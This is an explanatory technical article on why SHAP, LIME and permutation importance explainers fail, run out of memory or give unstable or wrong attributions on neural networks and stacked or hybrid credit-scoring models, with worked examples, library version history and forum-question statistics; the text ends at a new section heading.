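# Failed runs and unstable attributions: how reliable SHAP, LIME and permutation importance are on neural networks and composite models

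## What do SHAP, LIME and permutation importance calculate?

SHAP, LIME and permutation importance estimate how much each input of a predictive model matters to its output. A lender, for instance, may use a model to predict an applicant's probability of default from their income, debts and credit history, and may have to tell a rejected applicant which of these counted against them. If the model were a short linear formula, the lender could find the answer in its coefficients. But the most accurate models usually have thousands or millions of fitted numbers, none of which corresponds to income alone. Lenders and other users of such models therefore commonly run a separate program, called an explainer, which takes the trained model and some data and returns a score for each input feature. An attribution is the score an explainer gives to one feature for one prediction.

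All three methods send rows of data to the model and examine its predictions, so they are supposed to work on any model. However, they calculate different quantities, and much of the confusion about their reliability comes from this difference.

### Three kinds of model

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. Training adjusts the weights. For example, the credit-scoring network in *PDx* (2025), a paper on digital lending, has one input per applicant feature, three hidden layers of 150 units each, and one output unit. Its hidden units use the ReLU function, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Even this small network has 45,000 weights between its hidden layers alone (two blocks of 150 × 150).

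A stacked ensemble combines several models. The base learners take the features and each produce a prediction; the meta-learner takes those predictions and produces the final one. *An Optimised Greedy-Weighted Ensemble Framework for Financial Loan Default Prediction* (2026), which credits the technique to Wolpert, gives the formula

$$\hat{y} = g(h_1(x), h_2(x), \ldots, h_M(x)),$$

where the $h$'s are the base learners and $g$ is the meta-learner. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built such a model on 32,581 consumer loan applications. Four of their five base learners are gradient-boosted trees, meaning sums of several hundred small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The fifth is a neural network, and so is the meta-learner, a very small one with five inputs. Base learners tend to be overconfident on rows they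 have memorised, so Pratama and Tseng split the training data into five parts and had each part scored only by base learners fitted on the other four. The meta-learner learned from those held-out scores. It never receives an applicant's income or loan amount, so its weights cannot show directly what either of them does.

A hybrid pipeline chains different kinds of components, such as a neural feature extractor followed by boosted trees. In *Relational Graph Modeling for Credit Default Prediction*, Yang and Vasistha (2026) linked customers, earlier loans and individual repayments in a graph of about 31 million nodes. A graph neural network, which updates each node with averages over its neighbours, condensed each customer's surroundings in the graph into a list of numbers called an embedding. Yang and Vasistha then gave the embeddings and the ordinary tabular features to LightGBM, a library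 for boosted trees. An explainer applied only to the LightGBM stage can show that an embedding column mattered, but this is of little use to an applicant because the column has no meaning outside the pipeline.

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) treats stacking and neural feature extraction as two cases of a series of models, in which the outputs of one model become the inputs of the next. It adds a third case that is common in lending, where a bank's model takes as input a credit score produced by another firm's model. An end-to-end explanation treats the whole series as one function of the original inputs.

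### The Shapley value

SHAP's central idea, the Shapley value, comes from cooperative game theory, which studies groups that produce something jointly and have to divide it. Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953 (Hart 2008, *Shapley Value*). *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley 1967) describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". If players enter a room one at a time, and each earns the amount they add to the group's total, a player's Shapley value is their average earnings over every possible order of entry.

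Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) as a common framework for six existing explanation methods, some of which already used Shapley values. The features are the players and the model's output is the total. A coalition is a subset of features kept at their real values while the explainer treats the others as absent. Write $N$ for the set of all features, $M$ for their number, and $v(S)$ for the model's output when only coalition $S$ is present. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

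$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is the change in output when feature $i$ joins coalition $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

The formula does not define what it means for a feature to be absent, and most models cannot accept a row with missing values. The SHAP library replaces the absent features with values from background data, a set of rows that the user supplies. If there are several background rows, the library computes the output with each and takes the average. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the known features, and filling in background values matches this definition only if the features are independent of one another.

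For example, let the model be $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2 + x_1$, the input be (1, 1), and the background data be the single row (0, 0).

| Features present | Row sent to the model | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 |
| $x_1$ | (1, 0) | 1 |
| $x_2$ | (0, 1) | 0 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | (1, 1) | 2 |

Two features can join in two orders. If $x_1$ joins first, it raises the output from 0 to 1, and $x_2$ then raises it from 1 to 2, so each contributes 1. If $x_2$ joins first, the output stays at 0, and $x_1$ then raises it to 2. Averaging over the two orders gives $x_1$ an attribution of (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 and $x_2$ (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. $x_1$ gets the full 1 that it produces alone, and the two features equally split the 1 that comes from their product.

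The attributions add up to 2, which is the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the background row. An additivity check tests whether the attributions plus the baseline (the average output over the background data) equal the model's output. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They showed that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of one term per feature, only the Shapley value has this property along with missingness and consistency. Missingness means that an absent feature gets no credit. Consistency means that a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The result holds once $v(S)$ is fixed, so it doesn't help with choosing the background rows. It also applies only to the exact Shapley value, which hardly anyone computes for a large model.

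The reason is that every extra feature doubles the number of coalitions, and with it the number of predictions needed. Pratama and Tseng's data have 17 columns after encoding, which makes 131,072 coalitions. With their 200 background rows, the full sum would take about 26 million predictions to explain the model's output for one applicant.

### How each method gets its numbers

KernelSHAP is Lundberg and Lee's way around the full sum, and it estimates all the Shapley values together by linear regression. Each coalition becomes one data point. Its inputs are a row of ones and zeros marking which features are present, and its target is the model's output $v(S)$. The regression coefficients are the attributions. What makes them Shapley values is the weight on each data point,

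$$\pi(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)},$$

which is large for coalitions that contain almost no features or almost all of them. For the empty and the full coalition the weight is infinite, so the fit has to pass through both exactly. In the small example this forces the attributions to sum to 2. The two remaining coalitions have equal weight and would like $\phi_1 = 1$ and $\phi_2 = 0$, which sums to only 1. Least squares divides the missing 1 evenly, and the result is again 1.5 and 0.5. With many features KernelSHAP evaluates only a sample of coalitions, drawn at random in part. The SHAP library's default is 2,048 plus twice the number of features, or 2,082 for a 17-column model with its 131,072 coalitions. Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, a documentation page for another explanation library, accordingly describes the output as an approximation and recommends experiments with the sample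 size to learn how much the values vary.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) came a year earlier, in Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). To explain the prediction for one input, LIME makes many altered copies of the input, obtains the complex model's prediction for each, and gives more weight to copies closer to the original. An adjustable kernel width determines what counts as close. LIME then fits a linear model to the weighted copies, using only a handful of features. The coefficients are the explanation. Altered copies of a text omit some words, and altered copies of an image have some patches greyed out. For a table of numbers, Pratama and Tseng had LIME perturb the feature values themselves. Ribeiro and colleagues noted that if the complex model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.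 They suggested measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing the result to the user.

Permutation importance goes back to Breiman, in *Random Forests*, the 2001 paper that introduced a method of combining many randomised decision trees by vote. Breiman shuffled the values of one variable among examples that a tree had not trained on, ran them through the tree again, and recorded how much the forest's error rose. On the voting records of 435 members of Congress, shuffling one of the 16 votes tripled the error in telling Republicans from Democrats. Nothing in the procedure needs trees. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, the documentation page of a widely used machine-learning library, defines it for any fitted model: compute a reference score $s$, such as accuracy; shuffle column $j$ and compute the score again; repeat $K$ times; and take

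$$i_j = s - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_{k,j}.$$

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, prefer a ratio, which they call model reliance. A value of 2 means the model's loss doubles when the variable is scrambled, and a value of 1 means scrambling doesn't change the loss. Either version needs the true outcomes as well as the predictions because it measures lost accuracy, whereas SHAP and LIME in their usual form don't need the outcomes.

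The three methods give different numbers even for $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2 + x_1$. Around the input (1, 1), where $x_1 = 1 + a$ and $x_2 = 1 + b$ for small $a$ and $b$, the function equals $2 + 2a + b + ab$. If LIME's altered copies of the input vary $a$ and $b$ independently and symmetrically around zero, the $ab$ term drops out of the linear fit, and the slopes are 2 and 1. Permutation importance requires a data set, so suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent, that each is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and that the true outcome always equals $f$. Replacing $x_1$ with its value from another randomly drawn row then raises the mean squared error from 0 to 1.25, while replacing $x_2$ in the same way raises it to 0.25.

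| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | What the number is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value at (1, 1), background (0, 0) | 1.5 | 0.5 | share of the rise in output from 0 to 2 |
| LIME-style linear fit at (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | slope of the output near the input |
| Permutation importance over the data set | 1.25 | 0.25 | rise in mean squared error |

All three put $x_1$ first, by a factor of three, two and five respectively. None of these answers is wrong, and they need not match. On real models, the methods can also rank features differently. Pratama and Tseng compared SHAP and LIME on their credit ensemble and found that the two lists of the ten highest-ranked features had eight in common. The order within the lists agreed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.43, where 1 would mean the same order. With so few features, that correlation is hard to distinguish from chance (p = 0.18).

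### One prediction or the whole model

SHAP and LIME explain one prediction at a time, while permutation importance describes a model's behaviour only over a whole data set. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, call these two kinds of explanation individualized and global. Ribeiro and colleagues link the first to deciding whether to act on a prediction and the second to deciding whether to deploy a model.

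A feature can be important over the whole data set and still have an attribution of 0 at a particular input. For the same function and background row (0, 0), every coalition at the input (0, 1) gives an output of 0. Both attributions are therefore 0, although $x_1$ is by far the more important feature over the data set.

People often rank features globally by averaging their absolute SHAP values over many rows, as Pratama and Tseng did over 100 test applicants. The average discards the sign. In their ensemble, the more common sign of the attribution for a feature such as income appeared in only 53% of cases, so a high global score for income would tell a rejected applicant almost nothing about whether income had helped or hurt. Global scores also apply only to the model they were calculated for. According to scikit-learn, a feature with low importance in a poor model may be very important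 in a good one, so it makes sense to check a model's accuracy on held-out data before ranking its features.

### What "model-agnostic" promises

Model-specific explainers use a model's internal structure to reduce computation. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced, follows all coalitions down the branches of a decision tree together. It computes exact SHAP values for 1,000 trees of depth 10 over 100 features in 0.08 seconds. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes DeepLIFT, which compares the activation of each unit in a neural network with its activation on a chosen reference input, then propagates the differences from the output back to the inputs in a single pass. DeepSHAP adapts this backward pass to approximate Shapley values. Chen and colleagues later extended DeepSHAP to many background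 rows and to chains that mix networks, trees and linear models.

A model-agnostic explainer uses only the model's inputs and outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues required this of any explainer, partly because many of the best models were already uninterpretable and partly so that it would work on future models. This generality is mathematically sound. The Shapley formula depends on the model only through $v(S)$, which can be computed by calling the prediction function on rows. According to its documentation, SHAP can therefore explain "the output of any function" that takes a matrix of rows and returns one or more numbers for each. LIME's linear fit and permutation importance's column shuffling also need only predictions from the model.

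This is an advantage for composite models, because TreeSHAP cannot handle the neural network inside a stack and DeepLIFT cannot handle the trees. Pratama and Tseng wrapped the base learners, stacking step and meta-learner in a single function and explained that, because attributions from one base learner would describe a model that does not make the decision. They used SHAP's permutation explainer, which averages over sampled orders of the features and, despite its name, is unrelated to permutation importance.

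However, a function that can be called may still be too slow to call millions of times, and it may not behave sensibly on rows that combine values from two different applicants. Calling it also requires access. Chen and colleagues point out that a bank would need to run the credit bureau's proprietary model to explain its own pipeline this way, and the bureau will usually refuse.

### Four kinds of failure

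The easiest failure to notice is getting no result. The program crashes with an error, runs out of memory, or takes so long that someone stops it. At 1,000 predictions per second, the 26 million predictions in the full Shapley sum above would take more than seven hours for one applicant.

Run-to-run instability is variation in attributions when the same explainer runs again on the same model and input. It comes from random sampling, which is why Chen and colleagues call the estimates of model-agnostic methods "inherently variable". Repeated shuffling shows the same effect in permutation importance. In scikit-learn's example, a linear model of diabetes progression, the top two features score 0.204 and 0.176 over 30 shuffles, with standard deviations of about 0.05 each, so a single shuffle could easily reverse their order. More sampling reduces this variation but takes more computing time.

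Retraining instability, the variation between models trained on the same data with different random seeds or settings, is harder to fix. Suppose that two columns of a data set are identical. One training run may produce the model $f = x_1$ and another the model $f = x_2$. Their predictions agree on every row, but at the input (1, 1) with background (0, 0), the exact attributions are (1, 0) for the first model and (0, 1) for the second. Each explanation is correct for its own model, so extra sampling doesn't remove the difference. Fisher and colleagues call the general problem the Rashomon effect. They propose reporting the range of importance that a feature takes across all models of nearly equal accuracy.

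The last failure is an explanation that is stable but unfaithful, meaning that it does not match what the model does. For example, permutation importance can understate features that are correlated with one another, however many times one repeats the shuffle. Shrikumar and colleagues give a clear case from their own method, DeepLIFT. Their example is a network that computes the smaller of two inputs, with a reference of (0, 0). At the input (3, 2) the output is 2, and neither input can raise it above 0 without the other, so each has a Shapley value of 1. DeepLIFT's standard rule for nonlinear units, the Rescale rule, gives 0 to the first input and 2 to the second. A rerun would return the same values every time, and they would pass an additivity check because they add up to the correct output. Shrikumar and colleagues devised a further rule to deal with such cases.

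## Why do explanation runs fail on neural networks and composite models?

A run usually fails because the model doesn't meet one of the explainer's requirements. The explainer may require a model made of decision trees, a flat table as input, or one probability per class as output. Most of these mismatches stop the program with an error message, and a few lines of code often fix them. Memory limits are harder to fix, because a model with thousands of input columns can exhaust the memory of an ordinary computer. Some mistakes produce no error message, and the run returns attributions for a different function from the one the user meant to explain.

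### Models and layers that the explainer does not support

With a stacked ensemble, the error can occur as soon as the user creates the explainer. *From Questions to Insights* (Roy, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Stack Overflow. A user passed a StackingClassifier, scikit-learn's stacked ensemble, to TreeExplainer, the SHAP library's tool for running TreeSHAP. The program stopped with a message that TreeExplainer did not yet support this type of model.

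TreeSHAP needs the split thresholds and leaf values of every tree, and the model's output must be a sum or average over the trees. A stacked ensemble doesn't have this form. Even if all its base learners are tree ensembles, the meta-learner may be a logistic regression or a small neural network, which has no splits. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list many additions to TreeExplainer up to version 0.52.0 in May 2026, including isolation forests, NGBoost and scikit-learn's histogram-based boosting, but no stacked ensembles.

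The fix is to use a model-agnostic explainer and give it the stack's prediction function. A common mistake is to pass the fitted model itself, which Python cannot call like a function. Roy and colleagues count "non-callable models" among the usual compatibility errors. Passing `stack.predict_proba` and some background rows lets the run start.

Neural networks have a similar problem at the level of individual layers. DeepExplainer, the SHAP library's version of DeepSHAP, needs a rule for each type of layer in its backward pass. Its documentation covers TensorFlow models and PyTorch modules, so scikit-learn's own neural networks and pipelines that mix networks with trees are not supported. If a layer has no rule, a TensorFlow run tends to stop. SHAP's *Issues*, the library's public list of bug reports, includes one from April 2024 in which DeepExplainer had no rule for TensorListStack, an operation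 that TensorFlow uses in loops such as those of recurrent layers. On PyTorch, the program prints the warning "unrecognized nn.Module" and continues with the layer's ordinary gradient.

That warning is harmless if the unknown layer is linear, but a nonlinear layer can make the attributions wrong. A bug report from the same month concerns Chomp1d, a layer that trims padding from the end of a sequence. Trimming is linear, so the gradient gives the right answer. But suppose an unknown layer squares its input, which is 3 for the row being explained and 1 for the background row. The output rises from 1 to 9, so the attributions should add up to 8. The gradient at 3 is 6, and multiplying it by the input difference of 2 gives 12, which is 50% too high.

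DeepExplainer's developers have added support for layers slowly, one at a time. Preliminary PyTorch support dates from November 2018, but Identity, a layer that returns its input unchanged, got a rule only in June 2025, and Flatten, which only rearranges numbers, in October 2025. Attention layers and custom activations deserve more suspicion than these two. The PyTorch version attaches its rules to layer objects, so it misses any nonlinear function that the programmer called directly, and it prints no warning when this happens. Defining each activation as a layer of its own solves this.

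If DeepExplainer has no rule for a layer, the user can switch to GradientExplainer, which doesn't need layer-specific rules because it averages ordinary gradients over many points between the input and the background rows. According to SHAP's project page, GradientExplainer is slower than DeepExplainer and makes different approximation assumptions. The user can also switch to KernelSHAP, which is slower still but works regardless of which layers the model has.

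### Inputs and outputs in the wrong shape

A model-agnostic explainer still needs a prediction function that accepts its input format. KernelSHAP and LIME's usual tabular explainer work on a table with one row per case and one column per feature. Recurrent networks, including LSTM (long short-term memory) networks, take a three-dimensional block of cases, time steps and measurements. Passing such a block to KernelSHAP causes a shape error. The usual fix is to flatten each case into one row for the explainer and restore the original shape inside the prediction function. LIME also has a separate explainer for recurrent data.

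LIME has a further requirement for classifiers, which is a column of probabilities for each class. Many neural networks for yes-or-no questions return a single number, the probability of "yes", and some classifiers return only a label. The single number is easy to repair by adding its complement as another column. A model that returns only labels needs a calibration step first, to turn its scores into probabilities. The function below makes a network with 50 time steps and 100 measurements per step usable with LIME's tabular explainer:

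```python
def class_probabilities(rows):               # rows: a flat table
    x = rows.reshape(-1, 50, 100)            # restore the time steps
    p = network.predict(x, batch_size=1024)  # one probability per case
    p = p.reshape(-1)
    return np.column_stack([1 - p, p])       # one column per class
```

The same function works for KernelSHAP, although returning `p` alone is simpler there. The function also limits how many rows the network processes at once. However, the explainer now has to handle 5,000 columns, which uses more memory.

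Some networks take several separate inputs, such as a customer's transaction history and a row of personal details. DeepExplainer accepts these as a list and returns a list of attributions in the same order, but Roy and colleagues found users who got missing or inconsistent attributions for such models. For KernelSHAP, the user can join the inputs into one table and have the prediction function split them again.

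Pipelines that select columns by name can fail with a missing-column error, because the explainer may convert the user's data frame to a plain array without column names. If this happens, the prediction function should rebuild the data frame with the original names and data types before calling the pipeline. The data types matter because a plain array that mixes numbers and text stores every value as a generic object, and a preprocessing step may then treat income as a category.

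### Changes in library versions

An explainer depends on the machine-learning framework, NumPy (the usual Python library for arrays) and often the model's internal file format, and any of these can change without notice. The table lists some changes in the SHAP library that affected ordinary users.

| SHAP version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42.0 | July 2023 | adapted the code to type names in NumPy 1.24 |
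| 0.45.0 | March 2024 | attributions for models with several outputs come as one array instead of a list |
| 0.46.0 | June 2024 | support for NumPy 2, Keras 3 and TensorFlow 2.16; fix for networks with 16-bit numbers |
| 0.51.0 | March 2026 | fix for undefined results from TreeExplainer with small background data |
| 0.52.0 | May 2026 | fix for TreeExplainer crashes on pandas columns that allow missing values |

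Repairs can take months. In early March 2024 a maintainer reported that the library's automatic tests were failing with TensorFlow 2.16, and the version that supported it came out in late June. New versions can also break working code and saved explainers. Within two weeks of the release of 0.45.0, a user reported that it had broken a PyTorch example in the library's own documentation. According to the *Release notes* of one model deployment platform, version 0.46 cannot use KernelSHAP explainers saved with older versions. Similar failures occur in R, where an update to the torch package broke one of the estimation methods in shapr, a package for Shapley values, until its developers released a fix.

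Version 0.52.0 is no longer the latest SHAP release; the project page listed 0.54.1, dated 16 October 2026. According to the release notes, the 0.53.0 release candidate no longer requires Numba, a compiler package, which should make SHAP easier to install. The only entry for DeepExplainer in those notes is the removal of outdated warnings about TensorFlow versions. The project page still describes PyTorch support as "preliminary", eight years after it began.

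The practical remedy is to record the exact versions of SHAP, NumPy and the framework that worked together, and to rerun one saved explanation after any upgrade. If an error looks like a bug in SHAP, its *Contributing guidelines* suggest installing the development version to see whether someone has already fixed it.

### How common are these errors?

Roy and colleagues tried to count these problems using 663 questions about explanation tools, mainly SHAP and LIME, from Stack Overflow's data as of July 2024. Two people sorted the questions by hand into seven groups. The researchers also surveyed 52 practitioners about which kind of problem had most affected their use of these tools.

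| Problem | Questions | Share of questions | Unanswered | Named as worst in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model integration | 206 | 31.07% | 49.51% | 19.23% |
| Visualisation | 199 | 30.01% | 35.68% | 5.77% |
| Compatibility | 135 | 20.36% | 40.59% | 7.69% |
| Installation | 54 | 8.14% | 35.19% | 11.54% |
| Performance and resources | 45 | 6.78% | 44.44% | 9.62% |
| Disagreement | 14 | 2.11% | 21.43% | 36.54% |
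| Data transformation | 10 | 1.50% | 70% | 5.77% |

In their scheme, compatibility covers conflicts with frameworks and unsupported configurations. Integration covers cases where the tool works but does not fit the model's structure or the user's workflow. The two are hard to tell apart. The StackingClassifier error, which they file under compatibility, could also be a problem of model structure. It is safer to combine the two groups, which gives 341 questions, or just over half. The performance group is also mixed, since it includes mismatched LIME probabilities and a question about importing a SHAP function. Its 6.78% therefore does not measure how often people run out of time or memory.

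About half of the integration questions had no answer. When the asker accepted an answer, the median wait was 800 minutes, or more than 13 hours. For installation problems, it was 2,114 minutes, or about a day and a half.

Disagreement, meaning conflicting explanations, accounts for only one question in 47 in the table, yet more than a third of practitioners named it as the problem that affected them most. Roy and colleagues suggest that users first have to get the tools running and only then worry mainly about inconsistent explanations. This is plausible, and there is probably also a simpler reason. A crash produces an error message that a user can paste into a question and a stranger can recognise, whereas conflicting rankings produce no message, and asking which one is right doesn't suit a programming site well. The number of questions about a problem is therefore a poor measure of how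 much it matters.

The survey figure is rough because it represents 19 people, against 10 who named integration, and academics were the largest professional group among the respondents. "Disagreement" also covers different things. Judging by its title, one question in this group is about whether variables should have the same ranking in a neural network and a random forest. Those explanations may differ because the models themselves differ.

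Sayyadnejad, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the black box*, used topic-modelling software to group discussions from Stack Overflow and two related forums, for artificial intelligence and data science, then refined the groups by hand. Troubleshooting was the largest category, at 38.14%, followed by feature interpretation at 20.22% and visualisation at 14.31%. Visualisation has half the share that Roy and colleagues gave it, which suggests that the percentages depend a good deal on who draws the categories. Both studies found that much of the demand for help is about getting the tools to work. Sayyadnejad and colleagues also found that many questions about library versions remained unanswered, and that questions about explanation tools were harder to answer than other machine-learning questions. SHAP dominated the discussions, but LIME was among the tools with the most difficult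 questions.

### Why KernelSHAP runs out of memory

KernelSHAP has to evaluate every sampled coalition against every background row, and each combination is a complete row of model input. For $K$ coalitions, $B$ background rows and $P$ columns, a table of all these inputs contains

$$K \times B \times P$$

numbers. The default $K$, 2,048 plus twice the number of columns, counts only varying columns, meaning those in which the case differs from at least one background row. If all columns vary, the table therefore has $B\,(2P^2 + 2048P)$ entries, and for wide data its size grows with the square of the number of columns.

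The flattened sequence network above has 5,000 columns. That gives 12,048 coalitions, and with 100 background rows the table has 12,048 × 100 × 5,000 entries, or about 6 billion. At 8 bytes per entry, a single explanation needs 48 GB.

| Columns | Background rows | Coalitions | Size of the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 200 | 2,082 | 0.06 GB |
| 500 | 100 | 3,048 | 1.2 GB |
| 5,000 | 100 | 12,048 | 48 GB |
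| 20,000 | 100 | 42,048 | 673 GB |

The first row has the dimensions of Pratama and Tseng's credit data, which any laptop can handle. The calculation assumes that the program builds the whole table before it calls the model. A program could in principle work through the coalitions in batches instead, because the regression uses only one average output per coalition.

The network also needs memory. In the example, it receives 1.2 million rows. If it processed them all at once, the outputs of one hidden layer of 150 units would take another 0.7 GB, at 4 bytes each. Predicting in batches, as in the function above, removes this extra memory but does not shrink the table. Explaining fewer cases does not help either, because the 48 GB is for one case.

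The most effective remedy is to treat related columns as one feature. If the 5,000 columns come from 100 measurements and each measurement enters or leaves a coalition as a whole, the default number of coalitions falls to 2,248 and the table shrinks to 9 GB. The explanation then has one score per measurement instead of one per measurement and time step, which is often what the reader wants. Cutting the background data from 100 rows to 10 reduces the table to 4.8 GB, but it also changes the baseline and therefore what SHAP estimates. Sampling fewer coalitions saves memory but makes the attributions noisier. PermutationExplainer, an alternative in the SHAP library since December 2019, does not fit a single regression to all the coalitions.

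### A test on 22 event logs

Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026), in *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, show how often this limit can matter. They trained models to predict the outcome of a process, such as the handling of a traffic fine or the treatment of a sepsis patient, from the sequence of steps recorded in an event log. They used 22 datasets from a standard benchmark, with up to 130,000 sequences of up to 1,800 events, and trained a neural network and an XGBoost boosted-tree model on each. They encoded the events as columns of zeros and ones, so long sequences with many kinds of event produced very wide tables. For each model, they explained ten correctly predicted cases, ten times each with different random seeds, on a computer with 32 GB of memory.

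LIME finished on all 22 datasets, but KernelSHAP ran out of memory on 12 of them, even with settings meant to reduce its memory use. It failed on the same 12 datasets for both models, so the cause was probably the explainer's own data and not the network.

The number of distinct sequences fits the pattern of failures better than the width of the data does. KernelSHAP finished on all nine datasets with 752 or fewer distinct sequences, and on only one of the 13 with more. Width alone doesn't account for the pattern, since KernelSHAP failed on three datasets with only 26 kinds of event and finished on one with 396. The formula would predict more failures on datasets with more distinct sequences if the background data grew with that number, but Yaacov and colleagues do not report how many background rows they used.

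They also measured how stable the explanations were. For each run they added features in order of importance until every case in the dataset with the same values for those features got the same prediction. They then compared the resulting sets across the ten seeds with the Variable Stability Index, where 1 means full agreement. The table gives averages of their scores. Its last column covers only the ten datasets on which KernelSHAP finished, since an average over all 22 would compare the tools on different data.

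| Model | Explainer | Datasets finished | Stability, all finished | Stability, shared ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | KernelSHAP | 10 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Neural network | LIME | 22 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Neural network | AC4PM | 22 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| XGBoost | KernelSHAP | 10 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| XGBoost | LIME | 22 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| XGBoost | AC4PM | 22 | 0.88 | 0.83 |

KernelSHAP's average score for the neural network combines two very different groups of datasets. It scored between 0.78 and 1 on the seven datasets with at most 26 kinds of event, but between 0.23 and 0.34 on the three with more than 300. So a run that only just fits into memory may give an answer that changes with the seed. LIME finished every run but was not dependable either. Its scores on the network ranged from 0.28 to 0.96 and tended to fall as the sequences got longer.

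Yaacov and colleagues proposed AC4PM, a method that estimates which events caused a prediction by comparing the case with real and simulated sequences. They chose the stability measure and the settings of the competing tools, so their comparison is not neutral. Even so, KernelSHAP was more stable than AC4PM on XGBoost in eight of the ten datasets where KernelSHAP finished. AC4PM was also slow on long sequences, taking up to 11 minutes per case where LIME took 41 seconds. They used KernelSHAP on XGBoost to keep the comparison consistent, but someone who only wanted SHAP values for that model would use TreeSHAP, which needs no such table. The scores don't measure whether a tool identified the right events, because the datasets don't include correct answers.

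### Runs that finish but explain the wrong function

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. It should be inactive when the network makes real predictions, but in PyTorch the user has to turn it off by putting the model into evaluation mode. If the model is still in training mode and the dropout rate is one half, PyTorch sets a unit with the value 1 to 0 half of the time and doubles it to 2 otherwise, so the explainer receives outputs that the deployed model would never give.

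Errors from batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, are harder to notice. In training mode it uses the average and spread of the current batch, so the prediction for one applicant depends on the other rows in the batch. During an explanation, those are the explainer's artificial rows, so the results may be wrong even if they are the same on every run.

According to SHAP's documentation, DeepExplainer looks for the switches that control training mode in TensorFlow models and assumes they are off. KernelSHAP, LIME and permutation importance have no access to the inside of the model, so the prediction function must ensure that training mode is off. In PyTorch, calling `model.eval()` first does this. A quick test is to predict the same row twice, then once more as part of a larger batch. The three results for that row should be identical apart from rounding.

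A classifier has one output per class, and a user can easily explain the wrong one. With two classes, the probabilities add up to 1, so the attributions for one class are the exact negatives of those for the other. A lender who mixes up the columns for "repays" and "defaults" will tell every rejected applicant that the features that hurt their application most had helped it.

The change of format in version 0.45.0 makes this kind of mistake more likely. An example on SHAP's project page classifies irises into three species from four measurements. It takes the first item of the result and then that item's first row. In the old list format, this gave the four attributions of the first flower for the first species. In the new array, it gives three numbers, the first measurement's attributions for each of the three species. The page still had the old expression when 0.54.1 was current. Some plotting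 functions compare the dimensions and stop, but code that only averages or sorts the numbers will run. TreeExplainer adds to the risk because the shape of its results for two-class problems differs between types of model, according to a clarification in version 0.51.0. It is best to print the dimensions of the result and select the class explicitly by name or position. The attributions for that class, plus its baseline, should add up to the class's output.

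Attributions from different explainers can also be on different scales. By default, TreeExplainer explains the raw score of most boosted-tree classifiers, which is in log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a probability $p$. KernelSHAP explains whatever the prediction function returns, usually a probability. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 95% only to 98%. A feature that mostly affects borderline applicants can therefore rank higher on the probability scale than on the log-odds scale. Someone who compares TreeExplainer's values for one model with KernelSHAP's for another may mistake this effect of scale for a real difference between the models.

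The fix is to choose one scale and set it explicitly. KernelExplainer's `link="logit"` option converts probabilities to log-odds before fitting. According to SHAP's release notes, the developers fixed errors in this conversion in version 0.47.0 (March 2025), so results from earlier versions are worth recomputing.

Sometimes the error comes from a bug in the library rather than a mistake by the user. SHAP version 0.47.1 corrected wrong SHAP values for tree models trained in newer versions of scikit-learn on data with missing values. Version 0.52.0 fixed a similar bug in the GPU version of TreeExplainer, which could send missing values down a different branch from the one XGBoost uses.

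The additivity check can catch some of these errors, because attributions computed from the wrong structure often have the wrong sum. The SHAP library has had this check for DeepExplainer and TreeExplainer since November 2019, but for PyTorch networks only since October 2023. Before then, a PyTorch user with an unsupported layer could get wrong attributions with only a warning. The check is now on by default and stops the run with an error if the sum is too far off.

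Setting `check_additivity=False` suppresses the error by skipping the test, and the program returns the attributions anyway. This is partly excusable because the check has raised false alarms. The developers loosened an overly strict tolerance in 2019 and fixed an integer overflow in 2025. But the error may equally come from a layer without a rule, as in the squaring example, where the attributions added up to 12 instead of 8.

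Before switching off the additivity check, the user should calculate the gap by hand, subtracting the baseline and the sum of the attributions from the model's output. A gap of a millionth on a probability is rounding error, but a gap of several percentage points means the attributions are wrong, and the fix is to upgrade the library, replace the layer or change the explainer.

Attributions can pass the additivity check and still be wrong. KernelSHAP's attributions always add up to the output, so they pass however few coalitions it has sampled. They also pass if the user has left dropout on or picked the wrong class, because they then add up to the wrong output. A better test for DeepExplainer is to build a small network with the same kinds of layer and about ten inputs, then compare DeepExplainer's attributions with those from SHAP's ExactExplainer on the same background rows. Ten inputs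 give only 1,024 coalitions, so computing the exact Shapley values takes seconds. DeepExplainer's values will differ somewhat because they are approximations, but a large difference or a reversed sign suggests that it handles one of the layers badly.

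## Why does KernelSHAP give different answers for the same prediction?

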